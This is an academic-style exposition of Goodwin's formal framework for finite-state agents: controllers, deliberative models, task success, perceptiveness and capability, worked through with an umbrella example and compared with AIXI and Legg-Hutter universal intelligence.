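An agent can also keep its memory outside the controller. A reply in the discussion of *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* explains that if the environment records an agent's commands and later shows them to it, the two together can do things that a finite controller cannot do alone. Suppose the umbrella agent can see a lamp, which it switches on after each wet reading and off after each dry one. A single-state controller can then open the umbrella when the reading is wet and the lamp is already on. By Goodwin's definition this agent is reflexive, but an agent that opens its umbrella at the same times and leaves the lamp off need not be.

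### Inside the deliberative controller

Although Goodwin judges success by behaviour, he describes the memory of one kind of controller in detail. A deliberative agent has a model of the world and uses it to choose commands that it predicts will accomplish the task. Whether a successful controller must contain such a model is a separate question. The deliberative controller's memory has six parts:

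- *interpret*, a model of the sensors, which pairs external states with the percepts they could produce;
- *project*, a model of the effects of commands, which pairs an external state and a command with the external states that could follow;
- the estimated external state, a set of external states that fit what the agent knows;
- the plan, which is a controller inside the controller;
- the task;
- the working memory.

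*Interpret* and *project* are relations, not functions, so they can pair one input with several outputs. For example, the thermometer from the previous section sometimes reads a degree too high or too low, so the correct version of *interpret* pairs a room at 20 degrees with readings of 19, 20 and 21. The relation lists the possible readings without giving their probabilities.

Suppose a deliberative controller runs the heating with this thermometer. It estimates that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and it sends "on". According to *project*, one time step of heating raises the temperature by one or two degrees, so the room should now be at 20, 21 or 22. The next reading is 20, which *interpret* pairs with true temperatures of 19, 20 and 21. Only 20 and 21 are on both lists, so they become the new estimate. Goodwin doesn't prescribe this procedure, but the two relations contain everything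 it requires.

*Project* combines the work of two functions outside the controller, *effects* and *consequence*. Goodwin mentions that an agent could model them separately. To move a block east, the agent could first work out that the block needs a push on its west side, and then work out how to make one of its own hands push there. He merges the two models to keep the definitions simple.

The plan has the same form as any other controller, with the working memory as its state. If the umbrella table were a plan, the working memory would contain D or W. The agent chooses commands by following the plan and deliberates by changing it, for instance by adding a row to the table. Goodwin requires every version of the plan to accept all percepts the mechanism can generate and to issue only commands the mechanism can accept. The agent can therefore act on a provisional plan while it works on a better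 one.

To test a plan, the agent simulates it. It starts from an imagined external state and uses *interpret* to find a percept that this state could produce. The plan turns the percept and the working memory into a command, and *project* gives an external state that could follow. The agent then repeats these steps from that state. Since *interpret* and *project* can each have several possible results at each step, the simulation branches into a set of predicted chronicles. The agent predicts success from a given initial state only if every branch accomplishes the task.

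### Predictive, interpretive, rational and sound

Goodwin defines four properties of deliberative agents, two of which concern whether the agent's models match the facts. The correct *project* relation pairs an external state x and a command c with an external state y if some state indistinguishable from x leads to a state indistinguishable from y when the mechanism carries out c. Without this allowance for hidden chance outcomes, a correct model would have to predict the result of every coin toss. An agent is predictive if its *project* relation is correct at the start.

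This is stricter than Goodwin's informal description, which only requires the model to be accurate enough for the agent to predict how it can achieve the task. The formal definition requires *project* to be right about every possible external state and every command, so an umbrella agent with one false entry about the tides on another continent is not predictive. Under Goodwin's less strict comparative version, one agent is at least as predictive as another with the same task and effectors if it makes every correct prediction the other makes and no mistake the other avoids. Two agents that make different mistakes may not be comparable.

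An agent is interpretive if its *interpret* relation is the correct one at the start. The correct relation pairs an external state x with a percept if some state indistinguishable from x produces that percept. This condition depends on whether the agent models its sensors correctly, not on how informative they are. For example, if a thermometer always reads 20, the correct relation pairs every temperature with the reading 20. An agent that starts with this relation is interpretive, even though it can't learn anything about the temperature from the thermometer.

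An agent is rational if, whenever it replaces a plan, it predicts that the new plan will succeed from every initial state where it predicts the old one would succeed.

In the umbrella example, suppose the sensor always reads "wet" in rain and sometimes reads "wet" in dry weather, but never gives a false "wet" right after another wet reading. The umbrella must be open if it rained at both of the last two time steps and closed if it rained at neither. Otherwise, either position is acceptable. The agent's models are correct, and it currently plans to open the umbrella on any wet reading. Every simulation of this plan has a branch in which a false reading opens the umbrella after two dry steps, so the agent does not predict success from any initial state. The two-state plan succeeds in every branch. A rational agent may therefore switch to the two-state plan but may not switch back.

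Goodwin admits that this definition is very restrictive. If the old plan works from one initial state and a new plan works from a thousand others but not from that one, a rational agent has to keep the old plan. Plans are also evaluated from the beginning of the task, even if the agent revises its plan halfway through. But the definition is weak in another respect, because an agent that never changes its plan satisfies it, however bad the plan is.

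When some ways of accomplishing a task are better than others, Goodwin gives each external chronicle a number, its utility. A rational agent then adopts a new plan only if, from every initial state, the lowest utility it predicts for the new plan is at least as high as the lowest it predicts for the old one. One terrible outcome can therefore rule out a plan, even if that outcome is extremely unlikely. Goodwin would prefer to compare expected utilities, but he leaves that definition to future work.

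An agent is sound if it is predictive, interpretive and rational. A sound agent can still fail. Its mechanism may be inadequate, as when the umbrella is jammed or the sensor cannot detect rain, and then no plan can help. The agent may also be unable to think of a plan that works, since soundness requires it to judge plans correctly but not to invent good ones. Suppose the umbrella agent considers only plans with a single state. There are four of these, because each of the two readings can lead to "open" or "close", and all four fail at the task with the false readings. The agent correctly predicts that they will fail, but it never finds the two-state plan.

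The agent may also find the right plan too late. With two percepts and two commands, there are 256 tables with two states, 46,656 with three and nearly 17 million with four. An agent that tries every table of a given size will eventually find a plan that works, if one exists, but perhaps after a deadline has passed.

Soundness is not necessary for success. An ordinary thermostat has no model and still keeps the room's temperature within set limits. A deliberative agent with a false model can succeed if the model is wrong only about situations that never arise.

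### Why the definitions leave out learning

A deliberative agent stores its models in its memory, so it can in principle change them, and Goodwin describes learning as this kind of change. However, his definitions cover only what he calls simple deliberative agents, whose *interpret*, *project* and task are the same in every state of the controller. Their estimate, plan and working memory can still change.

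Because this restriction keeps an agent's models fixed, Goodwin can check them once, at the start, and the result holds for the agent's whole life. If an agent could revise its models, a false one could become correct or the reverse, so one would have to say when the agent was predictive.

The restriction also requires the task in the agent's memory to be its actual task. A simple deliberative agent can be wrong about its sensors or the effects of its commands, but not about what it is supposed to achieve, so none of the four properties tests whether an agent has understood its task.

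Under this restriction, an agent can still do some of what people ordinarily call learning. Suppose the heating may be weak or strong, and the designer makes its strength part of the external state. *Project* then contains entries for both cases and never changes. If the agent sends "on" and the room warms up quickly, the agent can remove the states with weak heating from its estimate. It has then learned that the heating is strong without revising any model. AIXI also learns by elimination, under a fixed formula. The method works only for possibilities that the designer included from the start.

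Goodwin suggests that an agent could learn by becoming more predictive, interpretive and rational, but he does not consider this a complete account of learning. He argues that learning should be judged by how well the learner generalises, so that practice at one task improves its performance at related ones, but his framework does not define which tasks are related. He also wants to give more weight to correct predictions about situations that are likely to occur. This is circular, because the agent uses its models to choose its commands, so a change in the models can change the commands and therefore the situations it is likely to meet.

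## Joining the parts and testing each by replacement

A sound agent can fail because its umbrella jams or because its sensor cannot detect rain, and none of the deliberative properties distinguishes these faults. Goodwin separates them by keeping some parts of the agent, replacing the others, and asking whether any of the resulting agents would succeed. This test requires a definition of a complete agent with exchangeable parts.

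A complete agent consists of a controller, a mechanism and an initial state for the controller's memory. The controller and mechanism have to match in two ways:

- the mechanism accepts every command the controller can issue;
- the controller accepts every percept the mechanism can produce.

The parts need not match exactly. A motor may accept a "reverse" command that the controller never sends, and a controller may have entries for readings that its thermometer never gives. A designer can therefore replace a thermometer that reads from 15 to 25 degrees with one that reads from 18 to 22 and keep the controller. The opposite replacement may not produce an agent, because the controller could receive a reading of 16 and have no entry for it.

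These conditions do not guarantee that a run can continue. Goodwin counts a percept as accepted if the controller has an output for it in at least one state, and a command as accepted if the effects function has an entry for it in at least one configuration. The controller from the previous section that has no output after two wet readings in a row therefore matches an ordinary rain sensor. Similarly, "close gripper" may have no entry for the configuration in which the gripper has fallen off. In either case, the run has no valid next step, and the definition of success does not apply to it. A designer can prevent both problems by supplying an output for every combination that can arise.

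### One step of the whole system

At any moment the system has an external state x and a memory state s. One time step consists of four function calls:

1. p = perceive(x)
2. (c, s′) = control(p, s)
3. i = effects(c, configuration of x)
4. x′ = consequence(x, i)

Suppose a room is at 19 degrees and its thermostat's stored bit is "off". The function perceive returns the reading 19. The control function returns the command "on" and changes the bit to "on". Since the switch is intact, effects returns a closed heating circuit, and consequence returns a room at 20 degrees. In the next step, the reading of 20 lies between the two limits, so the controller reads its stored bit and sends "on" again.

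All four are functions, and the initial external state already contains the outcome of every chance event, so an agent and an initial external state determine the entire run. Goodwin drops the memory from the record and keeps only the infinite sequence of external states x₀, x₁, x₂, … He evaluates this external chronicle as the agent's behaviour.

### Tasks as sets of chronicles

A task consists of an environment, a set of possible initial external states and a method of evaluation. In the simplest method, the designer lists every way of accomplishing the task, as a set of desired finite external chronicles. Each chronicle must obey the environment's laws and begin in one of the initial states. If the set includes a chronicle, it must include any other that differs from it only in hidden variables. Goodwin does not expect any program to store such a list, which is usually infinite.

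For the task "put block A on block B", the desired chronicles are all those that end with A on B, however long they take. Adding "by 5 pm" excludes those that finish later. For the thermostat, the desired chronicles are those in which the temperature stays between 20 and 22 degrees. A more lenient task might allow the room to exceed 22 degrees for up to three minutes at a time. A list of acceptable temperatures could not express this task, because the task limits how long the room can stay above 22 degrees.

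An agent is successful if, from every possible initial state, some prefix of its external chronicle is in the desired set. A prefix is the part of a chronicle from its start up to some moment. In the blocks example, the agent succeeds as soon as A rests on B, even if it later knocks A off.

Goodwin compares an agent's success with the correctness of a computer program. A partially correct program never outputs a wrong result, and a totally correct one also always halts with a result. An agent is partially successful if it never does anything wrong, but it is totally successful only if it also completes the task. By "success" Goodwin means total success, so a robot that stands motionless in front of the blocks fails. When a task has no deadline, no general procedure can determine whether an agent will ever complete it.

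### Maintenance tasks that succeed at once

The condition that some prefix is desired does not work for maintenance tasks. Suppose the thermostat task starts with the room at 21 degrees, which is within the limits. The shortest prefix of any agent's chronicle contains only this initial state. Goodwin sets no minimum length for the task's desired chronicles, so this prefix is one of them. Every agent therefore succeeds at the first instant, including one that never turns on the heating.

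If the task covers a known period, the designer can correct the set of desired chronicles without changing the definition of success. If the task lasts one day and each step takes a minute, the set should contain only chronicles with 1,441 states (the initial state and one after each minute). An agent's run has exactly one prefix of that length, and that prefix is in the set only if the temperature stayed within the limits all day.

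Endless maintenance needs a different definition, because no finite chronicle completes it. Every prefix would have to be acceptable. If every task required all prefixes to be desired chronicles, the blocks task would be impossible, since A is not on B at the start. A task could instead have two sets, one of permitted chronicles and one of completed chronicles. The agent succeeds if every prefix of its run is permitted and at least one is completed. The first condition corresponds to partial success, and the two together to total success. For endless maintenance, the designer can count every chronicle as completed, so only the first condition matters.

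*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), which also divides an agent into a controller and a body, treats achievement and maintenance as a single kind of goal. An achievement goal must hold long enough to be detected, and a maintenance goal must hold for longer. Requiring a holding time would prevent success at the first instant. With that requirement alone, though, a thermostat could let the room freeze on Monday and still succeed by keeping it at 21 degrees for the required 24 hours on Tuesday. The paper's problems also include failure states, which the agent must avoid. If temperatures outside the limits are failure states, Monday's cold counts against the thermostat.

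### Capable and perceptive

An agent is perceptive if some successful agent has the same task, sensors and effectors. An agent is capable if some successful agent has the same task and effectors, even if their sensors differ. Every successful agent is perceptive because it meets the definition with itself as the successful agent. Every perceptive agent is capable because the second definition only drops the requirement that the sensors match.

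| Property | Parts that stay the same | Parts that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | sensors, effectors, controller | none |
| Perceptive | sensors, effectors | controller |
| Capable | effectors | sensors, controller |

The definitions therefore show which part to replace when an agent fails. If it is perceptive, a new controller is enough. If it is capable but not perceptive, it needs new sensors, and probably a new controller to use them. If it is not capable, it needs new effectors.

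When every part may change, the result is a property of the task. Goodwin calls a task achievable if at least one possible agent succeeds at it. In his example, an aeroplane has crashed, and only walking robots and autonomous submarines are available to recover its flight recorder. A robot can recover it from land and a submarine from the sea, so one of them would work wherever the plane came down. The task is still not achievable, because neither machine can do it in both cases, whereas a walking submarine could. An agent must also succeed in both cases to be capable of the task, so the submarine is not capable of it, although it would be the right machine for a crash at sea.

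We can learn nothing about an agent's parts from some tasks. For example, if the task is to get the sun to rise tomorrow, every agent is successful, perceptive and capable.

Perceptiveness depends on the effectors because they determine what information the controller needs. In Goodwin's example, a large tank can cross a field without sensing bushes, but a small vehicle has to detect them because it can get tangled. His definition follows the usual order of work in robotics, where designers choose the effectors first and then look for sensors to guide them. He also considered calling sensors adequate if they supplied enough information for some possible set of effectors, but whether they were adequate would then depend on which effectors one was willing to consider.

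The effect of a poor sensor also depends on the task. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) describe a drone that has to fly between obstacles. Even a very noisy depth sensor is good enough if the same sequence of commands always avoids the obstacles, but if the gap can be anywhere, a poor sensor may limit what any controller can achieve.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) uses "capability" more broadly, to mean how well an agent's policy achieves goals up to a given complexity in an environment it observes fully. A robot with excellent arms and a useless controller would have little capability in that sense, but Goodwin would call it capable of any task those arms could accomplish with a better controller and better sensors.

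### Sensors that read the future

The definition of "capable" allows the replacement agent to have any perceive function, including one that reads the hidden outcomes of future chance events. The formal definition of a mechanism does not exclude such a function. Suppose an agent must place a chip on "heads" or "tails" before a coin toss, and succeeds if it bets correctly. An agent with a sensor that reports the stored outcome of the toss could always bet correctly, so any agent with an arm that can place the chip on either side counts as capable of winning every toss.

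Goodwin did not intend this, but he applies his sets of indistinguishable states only to tasks and to the correct models of a deliberative agent, not to the mechanism. The simplest fix would be to require the function perceive to return the same percept for every state in such a set. However, this would also rule out noise.

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) uses a similar construction that suggests a better repair. It rewrites a random decision problem so that its states have the form (s, p₁, p₂, …), where s is an ordinary state and each p is a random number between 0 and 1. Each time step uses up the next number to settle its chance events, so all the randomness is in the initial state. Policies may depend on s but not on the numbers, so every policy has the same expected value as in the original problem.

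To allow noise as well, each sensor can have its own list of random numbers, independent of the list that decides events in the world. The function perceive may then use only the visible part of the external state and the current number on the sensor's list. A thermometer can still read a degree too high, but no sensor can report the toss in advance. An agent with a suitable arm is then no longer capable of winning every toss and can expect to win at most half of them.

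### Why many agents are incomparable

The yes-or-no properties cannot rank two agents that both fail. Goodwin therefore replaces the desired set with a utility for each external chronicle. One agent is at least as successful as another at the same task if, from every possible initial state, its chronicle has at least as high a utility. He defines utility only for finite chronicles but applies it to the infinite chronicle of a whole run. The comparison is well defined if the task has an end time.

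An umbrella agent has a task that lasts one time step. The umbrella starts closed. It rains with probability 0.3, and the weather does not change during the step. The umbrella's motor is dead with probability 0.1. The controller receives one reading, "wet" or "dry", which is right with probability 0.8. Whether it rains, whether the motor is dead and whether the reading is right are independent. The utility is 1 if the umbrella ends the step open in rain or closed in dry weather, and 0 otherwise.

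With a single reading, memory makes no difference, so there are only four possible controllers. One never opens the umbrella, one follows the reading, one always opens it, and one opens it only on "dry". The table gives their utilities, with expected utilities in the bottom row.

| Initial state | Probability | Never open | Follow reading | Always open | Open on "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, motor works, reading right | 0.504 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
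| Dry, motor works, reading wrong | 0.126 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dry, motor dead | 0.070 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, motor works, reading right | 0.216 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain, motor works, reading wrong | 0.054 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, motor dead | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

No controller can open the umbrella when the motor is dead, whatever sensor it uses. None of these agents is successful, perceptive or capable under the yes-or-no definitions.

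The relative definition does not rank the controllers either. The controller that follows the reading does better than "never open" when it rains and the reading is right, but worse when it is dry and the reading is wrong. All six pairs of controllers are incomparable. Two different controllers respond differently to at least one reading, and each reading can occur in both kinds of weather. When the motor works, one of the two responses is right in rain and the other is right in dry weather, so each controller does better than the other in some case. Goodwin concedes that such relations are generally inadequate for common use, because most agents perform better in some cases and worse in others.

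Adding more situations makes the problem worse. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that if the environments include all the computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always sends the same command. If a rival did at least as well as a given policy in every environment and better in at least one, the two policies would have to send different commands after some history that both can reach. But some environment reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent sends the given policy's command, and 0 forever if it sends any other. The rival does worse there, so no such rival can exist.

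### Relative perceptiveness, capability and reactivity

A separate fault in the relative version of "perceptive" is that it is not a partial order, although Goodwin describes it as one. For one agent to be at least as perceptive as another with the same effectors, he requires a single agent with the first agent's mechanism that is at least as successful as every agent with the second's. A partial order requires everything to be at least as good as itself, but the umbrella agent is not at least as perceptive as itself, because no single controller does at least as well as all four in every row of the table.

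Changing the order of "some" and "every" removes the fault. The first agent should count as at least as perceptive as the second if, for every agent with the second agent's mechanism, some agent with the first agent's mechanism is at least as successful. When the two mechanisms are the same, using the same controller meets this condition.

Relative capability has the same form, but it avoids the fault if sensors can read hidden variables, because a sensor that reports the whole initial state lets a single controller choose the best available commands in every case. Without such sensors, the agent that bets on heads and the one that bets on tails each win where the other loses, so relative capability needs the same correction.

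The corrected relations resemble later comparisons between robots. *Information Requirements of Collision-Based Micromanipulation* (2020) uses a dominance relation based on whether one robot can simulate another, and treats robots that can simulate each other as equivalent. Majumdar and colleagues discuss a similar ordering of sensors, but they object that it leaves most pairs incomparable. The ordering also ignores the task, because it tests whether one sensor is as good as another for estimating the state of the world, even if the task requires only a small part of that information.

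Reactivity concerns how soon an agent obtains utility. For a yes-or-no task, Goodwin defines a reactive agent as a successful one, reasoning that it must have responded quickly enough to succeed. For a task with utilities, he compares two agents moment by moment. The first is at least as reactive as the second if its utility never falls below the second's, whatever the initial state, and it is also at least as successful. Suppose an agent loses one point for every time step it spends in the rain with its umbrella closed. An agent that always opens the umbrella after one step of rain is more reactive than one that always opens it after three.

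This relation also leaves many pairs of agents unranked. Legg and Hutter's agent that explores for 80 cycles has less total reward than its rival until cycle 640 and more afterwards, so neither is at least as reactive as the other. The relation does not measure reaction time directly, so an agent that responds instantly with useless commands gains nothing from its speed.

### Expected performance and the umbrella

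To rank every pair of agents, Goodwin adds a probability distribution over the initial external states. He represents it as a bag in which more probable states appear more often. For the umbrella, a bag of 1,000 states would contain 504 copies of the state in the table's first row. This one distribution covers the weather, the motor and the sensor's errors.

An agent's expected success is its average utility under the distribution. Its expected perceptiveness is the highest expected success of any agent with the same task and mechanism. Its expected capability is the highest expected success of any agent with the same task and effectors. He does not define an expected version of "reactive".

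The three numbers have a fixed order. The agent itself is one of the agents with its mechanism, and all agents with its mechanism are among those with its effectors. Adding candidates can't lower a maximum, so

expected success ≤ expected perceptiveness ≤ expected capability.

This argument still holds under the corrected rule for sensors. The agent's own noisy sensor uses only its own list of random numbers, so it is still among the sensors that the definition of capability covers.

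Goodwin defines these measures only for simple deliberative agents, which have models and a plan. The four umbrella controllers have neither, but we can turn each into such an agent by storing its table as a plan that never changes and adding models. The models can be wrong, because the agent never uses them.

For the umbrella's expected capability, we may choose any sensor. The best choice always reports the present weather correctly, and a controller that follows it fails only when it rains and the motor is dead. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the expected capability is 0.97. For the expected perceptiveness, we have to keep the sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time. The best of the four controllers follows the reading and scores

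0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.79.

The first term covers a dead motor, when the agent succeeds whenever it is dry. The second covers a working motor, when the agent succeeds whenever the reading is right.

Now suppose the agent's actual controller never opens the umbrella. It succeeds whenever it is dry, so its expected success is 0.70. It falls short of a perfect score by 0.30, which the definitions divide as follows:

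- effectors: 1 − 0.97 = 0.03;
- sensors: 0.97 − 0.79 = 0.18;
- controller: 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09.

These losses differ from what a designer would gain by repairing each part alone. If the controller never opens the umbrella, neither a perfect sensor nor a reliable motor improves the score. A better controller raises the score by 0.09 on its own. A perfect sensor then adds 0.18, and a reliable motor adds the last 0.03. If the designer repairs the motor after the controller but before the sensor, the motor adds only 0.01, raising the score from 0.79 to 0.80. The 0.03 is therefore the motor's contribution when the other parts are already as good as they can be.

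The losses also depend on the climate. If it rains with probability q, "never open" scores 1 − q and "follow reading" scores 0.82 − 0.1q. The two are equal at q = 0.2, and below that the best controller for this mechanism ignores the sensor. At q = 0.1, the expected capability is 0.99 and the expected perceptiveness is 0.90. The agent that never opens its umbrella also scores 0.90, so its controller, which lost 0.09 in the wetter climate, loses nothing here, and the sensor accounts for a loss of 0.09.

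More time can partly make up for a poor sensor. Suppose the task allows three readings with independent errors before the umbrella's position matters, and it again rains with probability 0.3. A controller that follows the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and its expected success is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.896, or about 0.88. No controller can do better with these readings. The loss from the sensor falls from 0.18 to about 0.09, but the controller needs memory to store the earlier readings.

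With four controllers, one can find the expected perceptiveness by trying them all. This is infeasible for a robot with a camera, so Majumdar and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the expected reward that any policy can achieve with a given sensor. The best achievable expected reward corresponds to expected perceptiveness, with rewards in place of utilities. For a one-step task, their limit depends on the best expected reward without any sensor and on how much information a sensor reading gives about the state.

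In the umbrella example, the best reward without a sensor is 0.70, and a reading carries about 0.164 nats of information (0.24 bits) about the weather. In one version of the method, the limit is the largest p for which

p ln(p / 0.70) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.30) ≤ 0.164.

The left side measures how far a success rate of p is from 0.70, the rate achievable without a sensor, so a less informative sensor permits a smaller improvement. Solving for p gives a limit of about 0.93, which is valid but loose, since the best controller reaches only 0.79. The state in this calculation must exclude the stored outcome of the sensor's error. If it were included, as in Goodwin's external states, the reading would appear to carry about 0.96 bits, and the limit would rise to 1.

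Majumdar and colleagues extend the method to tasks with many steps and test it on three problems, including a robot that catches a falling object and one that avoids obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. They compare each limit with the reward of a policy they found, to show how far apart the two are. Such comparisons can also show that one sensor is better than another for a task, if some policy with the first sensor earns more reward than the limit for the second. They suggest that such methods could help settle whether a self-driving car with only cameras must have more collisions than one with additional sensors, however good its software is.

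## How AIXI and universal intelligence reduce the agent to its controller

In the umbrella example, the agent lost 0.18 to its sensor and 0.03 to its motor. These numbers have no counterpart in the theory of AIXI, which has only a policy and an environment. The theory treats the mechanism, including the sensor and motor, as part of the environment. If the mechanism's functions stay fixed, we can move it into the environment step by step.

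### Absorbing the mechanism

The construction needs four ingredients:

- a world, meaning Goodwin's function *consequence* and the external states it permits;
- a probability distribution D over the initial external states;
- a mechanism, meaning the functions *perceive* and *effects*;
- a reward rule, a function *reward* that gives each external state a number.

We want to derive from these an environment μ in the AIXI sense, which gives the probability of each sequence of percepts for each sequence of commands.

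First, add the reward to the percept. In the external state xₖ, the controller receives

eₖ = (perceive(xₖ), reward(xₖ)).

Next, merge the effectors with the laws of nature:

next(x, c) = consequence(x, effects(c, configuration of x)).

A command now leads directly from one external state to the next, without a separate interaction.

Given an initial state x₀ and a sequence of commands c₀c₁c₂…, the function *next* determines all later states, and these determine the percepts. Each initial state therefore defines a function q that turns sequences of commands into sequences of percepts. The percept eₖ depends only on the commands before it, c₀ to cₖ₋₁.

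Finally, add up the probabilities of the initial states:

μ(e₀…eₙ | c₀…cₙ₋₁) = Σ(x₀ : q turns c₀…cₙ₋₁ into e₀…eₙ) D(x₀)

The sum includes every initial state that would produce exactly these percepts in response to these commands. If the initial states store endless lists of chance outcomes, a single state may have probability zero, so we use the probability of the whole set of matching states instead of a sum. The probability of the next percept after a given history is the probability of the percept sequence that includes it, divided by the probability of the sequence up to that point.

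Hutter takes the last step in the same way, assigning a probability to each deterministic environment q and obtaining μ by adding the probabilities of every q that returns the given percepts in response to the given commands. The earlier steps derive such a q for an agent with a body.

Only the controller remains on the agent's side. If we ignore how its memory works and record only which command follows each history, we have a policy π. The construction also requires D to be independent of the choice of controller. For μ to count towards universal intelligence, it must be computable and its total reward must never exceed 1, conditions that Goodwin does not impose.

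For the umbrella, with the utility as the reward, the result is a small table:

| Reading | Probability | Chance of reward after "open" | Chance of reward after "close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.38 | 0.605 | 0.368 |
| dry | 0.62 | 0.177 | 0.903 |

Initial states with a total probability of 0.38 give the reading "wet". Among these states, the command "open" earns the reward if it is raining and the motor works (0.216) or if it is dry and the motor is dead (0.014). The probability of reward after "wet" and "open" is therefore (0.216 + 0.014) / 0.38, or about 0.605. The table is enough to calculate the expected reward of any policy. For example, following the reading earns 0.38 × 0.605 + 0.62 × 0.903 = 0.79, as before. However, the table has no entry for rain, the motor or the sensor's reliability.

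### What the theory places inside the agent

Hutter calls the agent's machine, p, its policy. The machine's work tape corresponds to the controller's memory, but no part of the machine corresponds to a body. He suggests imagining an agent that receives images from a digital video camera and sends images to a monitor, but neither device is part of p. He discusses mortal, embodied agents only in the general remarks at the end of the paper.

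For Legg and Hutter, the agent is simply the function π. They mention sensors and actuators when explaining why their definition is so general. All information passes between agent and environment over "very general communication channels", so the definition does not depend on which sensors or actuators an agent has.

They made this choice because they wanted a measure that could cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and disembodied programs such as chatbots. Tests of animal intelligence show how hard this is, because the people who design them may favour human senses and movements. Rats, for instance, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a visual test could underestimate how well they learn.

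Leaving out the body only partly solves this problem. Υ can compare two policies only if they accept the same percepts and send the same commands. To compare a fly with a chatbot, a tester would have to translate the environment's signals into a form that each can receive, and the translating device is itself a mechanism. If π is a person at a keyboard and the percepts appear on a screen, the person's eyes and fingers are part of π, and poor eyesight could lower the score. Legg and Hutter mention the same problem with written intelligence tests for humans.

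They suggest that humans may not have a very high Υ compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human sense organs. A brain's skill at using its own body can therefore add little to its Υ, since most of the environments in the sum do not resemble what that body would deliver.

### Υ ranks policies

Legg and Hutter test their measure on a series of agents that differ only in how they choose commands. The weakest sends random commands. A "basic" agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each pair of observation and command. It sends the command with the highest estimated reward 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. A third agent bases its table on the last two observations, rewards and commands, and a fourth also plans two rewards ahead.

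Two simple environments separate these agents. In the first, the agent earns 2^(−k) in cycle k if its command differs from the previous one, so it should alternate between "up" and "down". The basic agent cannot learn this because its table leaves out the previous command, but the agent with the longer table can.

The second environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing in cycle k earns nothing, but in cycle k+1 the agent slides down whatever it does and earns 2^(−(k+1)). Over two cycles, climbing and sliding earn more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom except for occasional random climbs, while the agent that plans two rewards ahead climbs.

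In both environments, the observation is always the same empty symbol, so a better camera would make no difference. Legg and Hutter argue that universal intelligence, Υ, generally increases along the series, because each agent can exploit regularities that the previous one misses. The agents differ only in their controllers. Two robots that run the same policy have the same Υ, even if one has strong arms and the other has none.

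### Bodies that a controller cannot tell apart

Suppose a robot with a camera has to drive to a ball. The ball appears on the left of the picture, and the command "left" turns the wheels left. Now suppose everything outside the controller is mirrored. The ball is on the right, but the mirrored camera still shows it on the left, and the command "left" turns the wheels right. The robot therefore reaches the ball with the same percepts and commands as before.

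The steering must be reversed along with the camera. If only the world and the camera are mirrored, the command "left" drives the robot away from a ball that appears on the left, and the difference shows up in the next few pictures.

In general, let h(x) be the mirror image of the external state x. The mirrored system starts in h(x₀) with the same probability that the original starts in x₀. If a command takes the original from x to y, it takes the mirrored system from h(x) to h(y). After any sequence of commands, the mirrored system is therefore in the mirror image of the original's state. The mirrored camera and reward rule produce the same percept in h(x) as the original ones do in x, so both systems have the same μ.

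The controller cannot determine which system it is in through any experiment that uses only percepts and commands. This does not reduce the reward it can get, because the same policies are best in both systems. But an engineer who has to replace the camera needs to know which way round it is.

### What happens to perceptiveness and capability

After absorption, the mechanism and the world are both in μ, so the nearest equivalent of expected perceptiveness is the highest value that any policy can achieve there:

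V*(μ) = max(π) V(π, μ)

For the umbrella, this is 0.79, the same as the expected perceptiveness. Expected capability has no such equivalent, because it allows a different sensor, and a different sensor usually gives a different μ. To replace the sensor, we would first have to remove the old one from μ, and μ does not determine what would be left.

Suppose, for example, that the umbrella's sensor is perfect, but the weather can change between the reading and when the umbrella's position matters. At the time of the reading, it is raining with probability 0.38. Rain continues with probability 0.632, and dry weather turns to rain with probability 0.097. The motor is still dead with probability 0.1. Apart from rounding, the reading, the final weather and the motor have the same joint probabilities as in the original example, so μ is the same.

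In the original world, a perfect sensor would raise the agent's expected success from 0.79 to 0.97. In the new world, expected success is also 0.79, but the sensor is already perfect, and no sensor can report a change in the weather before it happens. Every policy therefore has the same value in both worlds, even though a better sensor would help only in the original.

### What a mechanism costs in bits

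Absorbing a mechanism can also affect the weight 2^(−K(μ)) that Υ gives to the environment. To describe μ, we can write a program that contains the shortest programs for the world, the mechanism and the reward rule, together with fixed instructions for combining them. The universal machine can tell where each part ends, because none of its programs is the beginning of another. Therefore

K(μ) ≤ K(world) + K(mechanism) + K(reward rule) + constant,

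where the description of the world includes the distribution D. The constant covers the combining instructions and does not depend on the three parts.

Suppose the world takes 1,000 bits to describe, the mechanism 300, the reward rule 50 and the instructions 100. Then K(μ) is at most 1,450. A mechanism that needs 10 more bits raises this limit to 1,460. If K(μ) itself also rises by 10 bits, the environment's weight falls by a factor of 1,024.

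However, K(μ) can be far below the limit. If a cap covers the camera's lens and the reward is always zero, every percept is the same and μ is very simple, even if the world is complicated. K(μ) is also below the limit for the mirrored robot. If the instruction "reflect" adds 20 bits to each of the three parts, the limit rises from 1,450 to 1,510, but K(μ) is still at most 1,450 because the mirrored system has the same μ as the original.

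The upper limit on K(μ) holds for every combination of world, mechanism and reward rule that produces μ, including the one with the shortest description. K(μ) is also no lower than the length of that description, up to a constant. To see this, take μ and construct a world whose state is a record of the history so far, plus stored random numbers that determine the next percept. The mechanism only has to output the latest observation, and the reward rule the latest reward. Describing this combination takes about K(μ) bits. The complexity of an environment is therefore, up to a constant, the length of the shortest description of a combination that produces it.

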